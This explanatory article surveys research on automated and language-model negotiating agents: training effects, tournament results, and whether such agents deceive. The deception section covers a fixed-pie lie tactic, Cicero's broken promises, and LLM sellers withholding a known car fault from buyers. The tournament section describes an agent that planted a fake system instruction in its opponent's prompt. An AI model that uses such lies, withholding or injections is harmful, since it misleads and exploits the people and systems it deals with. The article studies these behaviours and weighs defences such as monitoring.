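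In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) applied this penalty to two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then bargained over prices with GPT-4.1 for a reward. This time, imitation made the models bargain harder, and reinforcement learning then made them more willing to agree. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the larger model originally closed 97% of the deals that could have benefited both sides. After imitation it closed 49%, on much better terms. After reinforcement learning it closed 99%, but its share of the gains fell back to its original level of about 40%.

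After imitation training, the smaller model sold at a loss to an unfamiliar buyer, o3-mini, 0.25% of the time when no price could suit both sides. After reward-based training, this rose to 6.5%. The reward explains the increase, because a seller that accepted less than its reservation value got 0, the same as if it had walked away.

Before training, the 30-billion-parameter buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tended to open close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, and between the 12th and 20th rounds of training its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers and made more deals. From the 30th round it lowered them again, but kept the deal rate at about 90% by bargaining for longer. For a beauty product with a list price of $70 and a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at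 $50, while the trained one opened at $10 and paid $30.

The seller was also a language model, but the researchers' program blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer earned nothing by insisting on an impossible price. The stubborn partner had taught Chawla and colleagues' agent to compromise in much the same way. The buyer kept some of its toughness, and against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had not trained with, it closed 75% of the possible deals, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. It still came out ahead because it paid much less when it did buy.

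The old problems can return if training is too aggressive. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers of four sizes to bargain over contracts with seven to ten issues. For the smallest, with 2.3 billion parameters, they also tried a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times the standard one. Its average score rose from 0.422 to 0.473, but its language got worse. The share of its messages beginning with "I appreciate" rose from 16% to 53%, and 92% of its messages contained stray symbols from its formal offers. It also sent unfilled placeholders, such as "[mention your specialty]".

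This seller had also become stubborn. Its deal rate fell from 94% to 88%, and in failed negotiations it repeated the same refusal to concede in all 12 of its turns. It had trained against two GPT models, and it improved only against a newer GPT model. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it did no better than before training.

With a learning rate only three times the standard one, the same small model scored 0.460, reached a deal in 95% of its negotiations, and its English did not deteriorate. The largest seller, with 31 billion parameters, always reached a deal at this rate, but 30% of its messages began with the same three words, compared with 14% after longer training at the standard rate. The two versions scored almost the same.

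Fluency is therefore a much smaller problem than it was in 2018, though repetitive wording persists and heavy training can still damage a small model's messages. Stubbornness is still a risk, depending mainly on the reward and on whether the practice partner will refuse a bad deal. The high deal rates in these three 2026 papers come only from negotiations between language models. Tabacof and Joglekar, for example, told their buyers that any deal above their reservation value was better than none. None of the papers tested its negotiators on people, who had often walked away from the earlier agents.

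## Do tough agents exploit accommodating ones, and are the deals efficient?

A stubborn agent does well if its opponents give way and badly if they are stubborn too. It exploits an opponent when it gains because the opponent adapts to it. Suppose a candidate's agent usually settles for a high salary with no remote days, but accepts a middle salary if the employer refuses to concede. An employer that refuses gets a utility of 0.85 instead of 0.7, and the extra 0.15 comes only from the candidate's response to the refusal.

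An agent can get a larger share without exploiting its opponent. An employer with a second applicant may also get 0.85, because it can walk away. A Conceder candidate would make the same generous offers to any employer, because it concedes according to the time elapsed. Researchers often use "exploitation" more loosely, for any big win over a soft opponent.

In the job example, a tough agent insists on a deal worth 0.85 to itself and 0.35 to the other side. A soft agent proposes the good trade, a high salary with no remote days, but gives in if the other side refuses it. The table shows the candidate's utility first and the employer's second.

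| | Soft employer | Tough employer |
|---|---|---|
| Soft candidate | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.35, 0.85 |
| Tough candidate | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Being tough rather than soft earns an agent 0.15 more against a soft opponent but 0.05 less against a tough one, because two tough agents never agree. Each side therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, a pattern known as the Hawk–Dove game. Tough agents outscore soft ones as long as fewer than three-quarters of the opponents are tough. At three-quarters, both kinds average 0.44, although every agent would get 0.7 if all were soft. If an impasse were worth nothing, the threshold would fall to 30%.

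### The 2011 competition

Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, analysed how the entrants in the second ANAC negotiated with each other. Eighteen teams each submitted an agent and a scenario. Eight agents reached the final, which used one scenario from each finalist. If a negotiation ended without a deal, both sides scored 0. The researchers later ran the final 30 times, for a total of 13,440 negotiations, to get more reliable averages.

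| Scenario | Possible deals | Opposition | Discount factor | Average distance from the efficient frontier | Finalists' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice or Die | 3 | 0.840 | 1 | 0 | 0.137–0.571 |
| Laptop | 27 | 0.160 | 0.424 | 0.295 | 0.631–0.750 |
| Company Acquisition | 384 | 0.117 | 0.688 | 0.121 | 0.747–0.813 |
| Grocery | 1,600 | 0.191 | 0.806 | 0.492 | 0.668–0.765 |
| Amsterdam Trip | 3,024 | 0.223 | 1 | 0.254 | 0.739–0.929 |
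| Camera | 3,600 | 0.219 | 0.891 | 0.450 | 0.665–0.811 |
| Car | 15,625 | 0.092 | 1 | 0.136 | 0.786–0.958 |
| Energy | 390,625 | 0.445 | 1 | 0.149 | 0.037–0.682 |

The efficient frontier is the set of Pareto-efficient deals. The distances in the table are averages over every possible deal in a scenario, so they measure how easy it was to pick a bad deal, not how good the agents' agreements were.

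Scores varied most in Nice or Die and Energy, where opposition was strongest. In Nice or Die, the two sides can take 0.3 each, or one can take 1 and leave the other 0.16. IAMhaggler2011 averaged exactly 0.3 there, so it seems to have settled for the even deal. HardHeaded averaged 0.571, and this one tiny scenario accounted for more than half of its overall lead over IAMhaggler2011.

The next table gives each finalist's average score in both rounds. The last two columns come from the researchers' results for every pairing of finalists.

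| Agent | Qualifying round | Final | Its opponents' average in the final | Score against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.576 |
| Gahboninho | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.647 | 0.713 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.701 | 0.686 | 0.842 | 0.776 |
| AgentK2 | 0.702 | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.710 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.688 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.658 | 0.615 |
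| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.686 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.634 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.706 | 0.617 | 0.635 | 0.593 |

HardHeaded, the winner, lowers its demands on a preset schedule and makes most of its concessions late, though it concedes sooner when deals lose value over time. In negotiations with each of its seven rivals, it got more on average than the rival did. Its best result was 0.913 against IAMhaggler2011, which adjusts its demands to the concessions it predicts. Against a copy of itself, HardHeaded got only 0.576, the lowest figure in that column.

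The researchers also measured how far each agent gave way:

concession rate = (1 − m) / (1 − y)

Here m is the lowest utility the agent asked for, and y is the utility it would get from the opponent's favourite deal. The rate is 0 for an agent that never concedes and 1 for one that gives in completely. In the job example, a candidate that went no lower than the good trade would have a rate of 0.3.

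The finalists and five simple agents negotiated against a linear agent and against a Hardliner, which asks for its favourite deal until the deadline. Against the linear agent, HardHeaded had a concession rate of 0.04 and IAMhaggler2011 had one of 0.42. Agents that conceded less scored higher, and the concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. A linear agent concedes on schedule whatever its opponent does, so the tougher agents gained by waiting rather than by exploiting it in the strict sense. Against the Hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to score higher, but the concession rate accounted for only 20% of the variation.

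### Finding out whether the opponent will give way

Gahboninho, the runner-up, was designed to exploit opponents that adapt. In its first few offers, it lowers its demand to 0.9 and monitors the replies. If the opponent's offers vary a lot, Gahboninho treats it as willing to concede and gives up almost nothing from then on. If the opponent holds firm, Gahboninho makes concessions to avoid an impasse, and when time has almost run out, it can propose the best offer the opponent has made.

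Gahboninho scored 0.912 against IAMhaggler2011, which scored 0.634, but only 0.574 against HardHeaded, which scored 0.706. Giving way to HardHeaded did not raise Gahboninho's average, since a second HardHeaded in its place would have scored 0.576. The main effect was to raise HardHeaded's score from 0.576 to 0.706. Giving way did help in the Energy domain, where two HardHeaded agents never reached a deal and scored 0.

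Designers can also try to protect an agent from exploitation. In their review of the first six competitions, Baarslag and colleagues write that CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, tried to avoid being exploited while making its proposals as acceptable as possible, using a method based on reinforcement learning. We can't tell from its win how much this protection helped, because the agent also differed from its rivals in other ways. MiCRO protects itself more simply, by never getting more than one new offer ahead of its opponent.

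### Which strategies survive if designers can switch?

HardHeaded won a tournament with one copy of each finalist. Baarslag and colleagues also examined what would happen if designers could switch to a rival's strategy. They used the average score for each pairing to calculate the results of other line-ups. A line-up is stable if no designer could gain a statistically significant amount by switching while the others kept their strategies.

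With two players, no pairing was stable. AgentK2 was the best choice against Nice Tit-for-Tat, Gahboninho against AgentK2, and Nice Tit-for-Tat against Gahboninho. Designers who kept switching to the best reply would end up in this cycle, which did not include HardHeaded, whichever strategies they started with.

The table shows where switching led in eight-player tournaments. The last column gives the share of possible starting line-ups that led to each outcome.

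| Strategies available | Scenarios | Where switching led | Share of line-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | All eight | Eight Gahboninho | 92% |
| Top three | All eight | Six HardHeaded and two IAMhaggler2011 | 8% |
| All finalists | All eight | Seven Gahboninho and one Nice Tit-for-Tat | 37% |
| All finalists | All eight | A cycle in which HardHeaded scored highest | 63% |
| All finalists | Energy | Seven Gahboninho and one HardHeaded | 100% |
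| All finalists | Grocery | Eight IAMhaggler2011 | 54% |
| All finalists | Grocery | A cycle of tougher agents | 46% |

The Energy result closely resembles the Hawk–Dove game. The single HardHeaded agent gets the highest score because the other seven concede, but a second designer who switched to HardHeaded would get a lower score. In Grocery, many possible deals are bad for both sides, so an agent that only holds out may never find a good one. More cooperative agents explore more deals and have a better chance of finding one.

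Gahboninho appears in most of the stable results, so the researchers call it robust. This finding applies only to these eight strategies, and adding another could change the results.

### Does it pay to be nice?

Baarslag and colleagues concluded from the first six competitions that "it does not pay to be too nice", because uncooperative agents will exploit nice ones. The 2011 final offers only limited support for this. The analysis of that final classed HardHeaded, AgentK2, BRAMAgent and ValueModelAgent as the more competitive finalists, and they came first, fourth, sixth and eighth. The four nicer agents came second, third, fifth and seventh. The differences between fourth and seventh place were not statistically significant.

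ValueModelAgent shows how toughness can fail. It never accepted an offer with a utility below 0.7 before discounting. In the Energy domain its average utility was 0.037, so it must have failed to reach a deal in nearly all its negotiations there.

The ranking also depends on whether the organisers reward individual or joint utility, and ANAC has often had a prize for each. Adding each agent's average utility in the final to its opponents' average puts IAMhaggler2011 first, with 1.53, and HardHeaded sixth, with 1.36. A company that bargains with the same suppliers every year might prefer IAMhaggler2011, although the agent's opponents gained much more from its deals than it did. The organisers considered ranking agents by the number of negotiations they won, but rejected the idea because it would encourage agents to reduce their opponents' utility even when this also reduced their own.

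Results also depend on who else enters. Gahboninho won the qualifying round by 0.048, when the field included ten weaker agents, and narrowly lost the final. The scenarios had also changed by then, and the teams had had two weeks to revise their agents, so the change in opponents may not fully explain the loss. DoNA came second in ANAC 2014, but according to *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, all the other agents outperformed it in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios.

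### Warm and dominant language models

The results of a much larger competition seem to contradict the organisers' advice. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and all their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents held 180,098 negotiations, over the price of a table in the first round and over a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair in the second.

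GPT-4.5, a larger model, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

The table shows how much more or less an agent earned, on average, when its instructions scored 50 points higher on one of these scales. The average agent earned about $37 when negotiating over a table, $28 over a chair, 1,634 points over a job contract and 1,900 points over a rental contract.

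| Negotiation | Ending in a deal | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points | No clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

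Warm agents earned more because they reached more deals, though the terms of those deals were usually slightly worse for them. In the rental negotiation, agents that scored 50 points higher on warmth reached about 12 more deals per 100 negotiations. Dominant agents got better terms in two of the four negotiations.

Opposing agents also reported more satisfaction after negotiating with warm agents, mostly because these agents were more likely to reach a deal. In the chair negotiation, an extra 50 points of warmth raised the satisfaction rating by about 0.25 overall, but by only 0.01 among negotiations that ended in a deal.

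These effects are small. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned across negotiations. The researchers didn't assign the styles at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

Longer conversations were more likely to end in an impasse. Negotiations averaged between 7 and 20 messages, and an extra 50 points of dominance was associated with about two more. The length may not have caused the failures, because two agents that can't agree have more to argue about.

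MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two contrasting entries. One, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Opponents often walked away, so it struggled to earn much for itself. The other, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport, listen, and then use what it learned to get as much as possible. It did well for both itself and its opponents. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before bargaining.

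Another agent, Inject+Voss, exploited a weakness specific to language models. It sent its opponent a fake system instruction to list its offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but Vaccaro and colleagues report that it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction. The tactic is exploitation in the strict sense, because the agent gains from it only if the opponent follows the planted instruction.

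The contrast with ANAC comes partly from different definitions. A nice agent in ANAC concedes, while a warm agent in this competition can be friendly and still hold firm, as Therapist 2.0 did. Dominance is closer to what ANAC's organisers mean by toughness, and it did bring better terms in some deals.

The opponents also differed. HardHeaded could hold out because many of its rivals conceded before the deadline, whereas the language models failed to agree in a quarter to more than a third of their negotiations, so avoiding an impasse was worth more than a slightly better price. Tone could help agents avoid one because they wrote to each other in English, while ANAC agents exchanged only formal offers. But all the language-model agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit of warmth may partly reflect how that model responds to friendly messages.

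### How much value do the agents lose?

Programs that can exchange thousands of formal offers usually reach nearly efficient deals, as in the experiment that swapped opponent models. Baarslag and colleagues don't report how far the agreements in the 2011 final were from the efficient frontier, but their other figures roughly indicate how much value the finalists lost.

In Car, where opposition was weak, the finalists averaged 0.895, compared with at least 0.935 at the Nash point. In Energy, they averaged only 0.477, about 30% less than the Nash point's average of at least 0.687. Neither scenario discounted late deals, so the losses came from impasses and inefficient deals, though the scores don't show how much each contributed. In Grocery, the two sides could have averaged 0.867 but got 0.726, partly because late agreements lost value.

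A deal can also be on the Pareto frontier and still give the two sides much less total utility than another deal would. All three possible deals in Nice or Die are Pareto-efficient, but the even one gives the two sides a total of 0.6, while either of the others gives them 1.16.

Impasses caused most of the lost value in the language-model competition. When agents agreed on a rental contract, their combined score was about 5,470 points and varied little from one deal to the next. When they reached an impasse, it was 1,000. Since 37% of the negotiations failed, the overall average was 3,807, or 30% less than the average deal. For the job contract, the overall average was about 24% less than the average deal. The small variation among deals suggests that most pairs found similar trades, but it doesn't show how close those trades were to the best possible.

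The neural negotiators of 2017 also failed to reach a deal in many of their negotiations with people, though most of the deals they did reach were Pareto-efficient.

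## Did these systems learn to deceive?

Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their agents had "learnt to deceive", although nobody had designed them to. They found "numerous cases" in which an agent showed interest in an item worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as though making a concession. If they were right, a program rewarded only for good deals can discover a dishonest tactic by itself.

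### The hats, the books and the ball

In a published example dialogue, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and using rollouts bargains with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the agent, and the other items are worth nothing to it. The person gets 1 point for each book, 2 for each hat and 2 for the ball.

The agent opens by offering the ball in return for everything else. The person refuses and says the ball is worth nothing to them. The agent then asks for just the hats, and the person accepts. The table compares this deal with some alternatives.

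| Division | Agent | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person gets only the ball (the agent's opening offer) | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Agent gets only the hats (the final deal) | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| One hat each, and the person gets the rest | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The agent lost nothing by giving up the books, but doing so made the second offer look like a large concession. The person would have done better with one of the hats, and the apparent concession may have discouraged them from asking for one.

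However, the final deal also has the highest total of any division, so the agent might have reached it by asking for the hats at the start. The person never mentions the books, so we can't tell whether they thought the agent wanted them. The person made the only false statement in the dialogue, because the ball was worth 2 points to them.

The opening offer also has more mundane explanations. The agent scores 10 with or without the books, so its training gave it no incentive to leave them out. It had learned from human dialogues, and people often ask for more than they expect to get. An agent that asks for worthless items because they don't affect its score, or because it is imitating people, and drops them when the other side objects, produces the same transcript as one that uses them as bait.

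Researchers could help separate these explanations by counting how often this agent and the plain imitator ask for worthless items. They could then have the agent play the same games with and without such requests to see whether the requests improve its deals. Lewis and colleagues reported neither the count nor the comparison.

### How planning can favour a misleading message

The people in the training dialogues were generally honest, so the network gives misleading messages a low probability. But an agent that uses rollouts picks the draft message with the highest expected score, and Lewis and colleagues point out that a deceptive message may score well.

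Suppose the agent drafts two openings and simulates five endings for each. If it asks only for the hats, it gets both in three endings and one in the other two, for an average score of (3 × 10 + 2 × 5) / 5 = 8. If it also asks for the books and then gives them up, it gets both hats in four endings and one in the fifth, for an average of 9, so it chooses the opening that asks for the books.

This calculation does not represent what the partner believes. The agent needs only to predict what people tend to write next, and its predictions can reflect the effect of a false impression even if it has no concept of one. Lewis and colleagues described deceit as a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about the other side's beliefs, but their agent could have produced this behaviour without forming any.

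### Does deception require intent?

Deceiving people ordinarily means trying to make them believe something false. The hats dialogue is weak evidence of deception because it doesn't show that the agent was trying to change anyone's beliefs.

*AI Deception*, a survey by Park and colleagues (2024), counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Because this definition does not depend on intent, it makes the question easier to test. It also fits the position of the person negotiating with the program, who loses just as much whether or not the program meant to mislead them.

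A definition of deception that doesn't require intent can cover a lot of ordinary bargaining. A Boulware agent demands nearly everything until the deadline in every negotiation, which may lead its opponents to overestimate its reservation value, but few people would call its designer a liar. The hats dialogue doesn't meet even this broader definition, since one example can't show a systematic pattern and there is no evidence of what the person believed.

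How an agent misleads also matters. *Artful Paltering*, a study of human deception, distinguishes lying by commission (making a false statement), lying by omission (failing to disclose something relevant) and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). The agent in the hats dialogue made no false statement and would presumably have honoured its first offer, so it came closest to paltering.

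Human negotiators disagree about how much deception is acceptable. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) notes that the American Bar Association's code forbids lawyers from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but does not treat statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts. Others argue that such lies are unethical because they harm the other side.

### Cicero's promises

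Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022, played the board game Diplomacy against people and negotiated with them in English. One part of the program planned its moves, and a language model wrote messages to match the plan. Its developers described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

Park and colleagues disagree. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England, then told England it would help defend the North Sea. Promises like this are easier to judge than offers about books and hats, because researchers can compare what the program told each player with what it planned and did.

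The main defence of Cicero is that its messages were meant to reflect its plan when it wrote them, and that it kept revising the plan, so a broken promise could reflect a later change of plan. This answers some accusations of betrayal, but it works less well for the North Sea, where the agreement with Germany came before the promise. An agent that ignores its promises when it makes a new plan will also break them whenever doing so helps it, and this will mislead its partners whether or not each message was sincere.

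Meta responded to the survey by saying that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy. Players of that game expect to be betrayed, and Diplomat's designers had already let it break promises in the 1980s. Cicero's behaviour is less troubling in that context, but its promise to England still wasn't honest.

### A lie that looks fair

Other researchers have deliberately built deception into agents. LyingAgent, which misled people about its preferences, outscored an honest agent called Pinocchio in the first human-agent league. Gratch and colleagues had already worked out which lie a selfish agent should tell if it must also seem fair.

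They assume that people prefer equal and efficient deals and will honestly reveal what they want if the other side appears to do the same. People also tend to assume that the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own, a mistake known as the fixed-pie bias. The employer's agent made this mistake in the job example when it guessed that the candidate had the same weights.

The recommended lie exploits this bias. The agent finds out the other side's priorities and claims to share them. Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie, and illustrate it with a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. The man values each piece of fruit at $5. The woman values each apple at $10 and doesn't want the oranges.

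If both are honest, they can get $20 each. She takes two apples, and he takes the other apple and all the oranges. But if she says she likes all fruit equally, three pieces each looks fair. She takes the three apples and gets $30. He takes the oranges, gets $15, and thinks she got $15 too.

The gain can be smaller when both sides place some value on every issue. Suppose there are five issues that the parties can divide in any proportion, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to one side and the reverse to the other. An honest, equal division gives each side 10.5 points. If one side tells the fixed-pie lie, it can get 12.75 while the other gets 7.5, which is half of what the other side thinks is available. The total also falls, from 21 points to 20.25.

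Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 ways two negotiators could rank five issues. When the issues were divisible, the lie always helped unless the two sides really had the same ranking. When each issue had to go entirely to one side, the lie sometimes gained nothing but never did worse than the truth.

These results assume that the liar already knows the other side's ranking. If it doesn't, it can ask questions, such as whether the other side prefers apples to oranges, and claim to agree with each answer. This is riskier because the agent commits to a story before it knows which one would be best. In a simulation with opposite rankings, the fixed-pie lie earned the most once the agent had asked enough questions to learn the full ranking, but honesty earned more at some earlier points.

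To see whether people would be fooled by the lie, the researchers asked 75 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine taking part in a scripted negotiation over fruit. Everyone received the same offer, and only what the agent said about its own preferences differed.

| What the agent said | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer (1 to 5) | Trust in the agent (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed the same preferences as the person | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
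| Stated its true preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Said nothing about its preferences | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The lie made a greedy offer look fair, and people trusted the liar about as much as the other agents. But the experiment doesn't show that lying works better than dealing honestly, because the honest agent made the same greedy offer after telling people enough to see that it was greedy. If an honest agent had made a more generous offer, people might have accepted it as often as the liar's, though the agent would have earned less from each deal. The participants also had no money at stake in the offer and couldn't question the agent or make a counteroffer.

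### Would people let an agent lie for them?

An agent that acts for someone could let its user choose the tactics. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate 17 tactics from 1 (would never authorise) to 7 (would certainly authorise). The researchers combined the ratings for misrepresentation, withholding information and strategic displays of negative emotion into a deception score.

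People accepted some of these tactics much more readily than others. In the first study, with 741 participants, withholding information averaged 5.1, misrepresentation 3.7 and negative emotion 3.4. People who imagined programming an agent had an average deception score of 4.17, compared with 3.86 for those who imagined negotiating for themselves. In a second study, with 173 people, the difference was similar (4.00 to 3.74) but not statistically significant.

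This contrasts with earlier work by de Melo and colleagues, who found that people acted more fairly through an agent than in person. But de Melo's participants specified how their agent should respond to every possible offer, while Mell's approved or rejected general tactics. People may find it easier to excuse a general policy of exaggerating than to write out an unfair response to a particular offer.

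In the third study, 190 people rated the tactics, negotiated with an agent on IAGO for ten minutes, and rated the tactics again for use by their own agent. Each person faced an agent that was either tough or fair, and either polite or rude. The tough agents opened with an extreme demand.

People's average deception score fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after they negotiated with a fair agent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after they negotiated with a tough one. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, but the rise after a tough agent was not significant by itself. The clearer finding is therefore that a fair agent made people less willing to deceive, although Mell and colleagues emphasise that a tough agent made them more willing. The agent's rudeness made no reliable difference.

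None of the agents lied or withheld information, so people were not copying a deceptive tactic they had just seen. Mell and colleagues suggest that people respond to hard bargaining in kind, without distinguishing toughness from dishonesty. If so, the tough agents that win tournaments could make opponents more willing to use dishonest agents. However, the study measured only what people said they would authorise their own agents to do, and those agents never negotiated.

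### A competition that rewarded misleading

The 2026 ANAC main league made deception part of the score. *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) explains the idea with an example in which Anna and Bart divide apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. If both are open about this, they might split the apples. But if Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can "give up" the bananas and ask for all the apples and cherries in return. Lewis and colleagues thought their agent had discovered this tactic.

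The entrants could exchange only formal offers, so they could not make false statements. An agent had to mislead through its choice of offers. Each agent also had to estimate its opponent's utility function, and its score had two parts:

score of A = normalised gain of A + T(A) / (T(A) + T(B))

The normalised gain is the deal's utility minus A's reservation value, divided by the most that A could have gained. T(A) is the accuracy of A's model of B, and T(B) is the accuracy of B's model of A. The organisers measure accuracy by comparing the model's ranking of the possible deals with the opponent's real ranking. They use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. If there are no ties, this is the share of pairs of deals that the model puts in the right order.

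Suppose A's gain is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, while A's model has an accuracy of 0.8 and B's has 0.4. A receives 0.6 + 0.8/1.2, or about 1.27, and B receives 0.5 + 0.4/1.2, or about 0.83. The agents divide one extra point in proportion to their models' accuracy, so a larger share for A means an equally smaller share for B.

The rule rewards an agent both for modelling its opponent accurately and for being hard to model. If A improves its own accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9, its share of the extra point rises from 0.67 to 0.69. If it instead lowers B's accuracy from 0.4 to 0.3, its share rises to 0.73. When the two accuracies are equal, a small increase in A's accuracy helps A about as much as an equal decrease in B's. An agent with no opponent model gets none of the extra point, so MiCRO, which negotiates without one, would need one to earn a share.

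Hiding preferences alone cannot bring the other side's accuracy down to 0. In the job example, an employer that guesses that the candidate wants the opposite of what the employer wants ranks 27 of the 36 pairs of deals correctly, an accuracy of 0.75 before the first offer. To get this accuracy much lower, the candidate has to create a false impression.

Misleading an opponent's model can leave an agent with a worse deal. ANAC gave entrants an example agent with a frequency model. Suppose the candidate wants to mislead a simple model of this kind. It first asks for a high salary with four remote days, then for a middle salary, still with four remote days. Because the remote days haven't changed, the employer's agent wrongly concludes that the candidate cares more about them than about salary. If the employer is later willing to concede almost to its limit, it will offer a low salary with four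 remote days, worth 0.3 to the candidate. With a better model, it might have offered a high salary with two remote days, worth 0.85.

The rules removed one of the usual deterrents to deception, the risk of later retaliation. Agents met the same opponents several times but could not save any information between negotiations, so a misled opponent could not respond in a later one. Two agents that failed to reach a deal would still divide the extra point, so an agent that was good at hiding lost less from an impasse.

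The organisers changed their description of the challenge during the year. In February, *The 17th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Baarslag, 2026) invited agents whose main purpose was to "negotiate and deceive", and in March Baarslag announced the league under the title "Deception in Bilateral Agent Negotiation". The final call in May, *The 17th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition @IJCAI 2026*, replaced "deceive" with "conceal". "Conceal" better describes an agent that keeps its offers uninformative, but it does not cover one that creates a false pattern. The league's website still used "mislead" and "deceive" in the autumn.

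ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August. On the last leaderboard, which covered 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios, ChangAgent had 5,154 points and AgentNexus_2.0 had 5,092, while the organisers' default agent had 1,245. Because these totals combine the deal and the extra point, we can't tell from them whether the leaders made better deals, read their opponents better or hid their own preferences better, or whether deception raised their scores. Under the rules, the entrants' code will become available after the competition. Researchers could then test the effect of concealment separately by switching it off, much as they swapped components in the BOA experiments.

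### Language models that withhold a fault

Language models can mislead in a negotiation without being specifically trained to. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), seller models knew about a transmission fault, and every one of them withheld it when disclosure threatened their goal of getting a high price. A smaller model monitoring the negotiations flagged 83 to 179 deceptive events per 100 negotiations, depending on the pair of models.

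Qwen2B, a small model, produced the most events flagged as deception, although the researchers had expected more capable sellers to deceive more often. Stronger sellers produced fewer but more coherent deceptions. A count of flags can therefore understate the danger from a strong model, because one consistent story may do more harm than several clumsy ones. The count also depends on how accurately the monitor recognises deception.

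*PieArena* (2026) compared language models with business-school students. It found that the models differed in how often they deceived, and that benchmarks based only on the deals did not show these differences.

### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to test a claim with an offer. Gratch and colleagues suggest that the man in the fruit example propose the reverse deal, in which he takes the apples and the woman takes the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she would be just as happy with this deal. But it is worth nothing to her, so she has to accept a terrible deal or contradict herself. The man loses nothing if she accepts, because he values all fruit the same. In other negotiations, the reverse deal could be bad for the proposer, and an honest opponent might accept it.

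A company that tells different customers different things about what it wants also risks being found out if they talk to each other, and its reputation may then suffer in later negotiations. This can happen only if opponents can identify the company and share what they know, which the rules of the 2026 league prevented.

An agent can protect itself from deception by ignoring claims about preferences. MiCRO bases its concessions on the number of new offers it receives, so a false impression of what the opponent wants doesn't affect them. But an agent that bargains with people may miss good trades if it ignores what they tell it. Refusing to share its own preferences can also lose it deals. In the fruit experiment, people accepted the silent agent's offer much less often than the liar's.

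Designers can also change the rules so that lying brings no advantage, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein did when they had the postmen bargain over the odds of a coin toss. IFAAMAS (2026), a foundation for research on autonomous agents, gave one of its influential paper awards to their 1994 book on this approach, *Rules of Encounter*. Where such rules exist, agents don't need to detect lies, but both sides have to accept the rules before they start negotiating.

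Monitoring by a second model, as in *Thinking Out Loud*, is easier to add to an existing negotiation. The monitor can be smaller than the model it checks, which limits the extra computation. But it can detect that a seller is withholding a fault only if it has information about the fault or evidence of it. A buyer's monitor may have access only to the seller's messages, so this defence works best if the seller, or a platform that both sides use, agrees to give the monitor more information.
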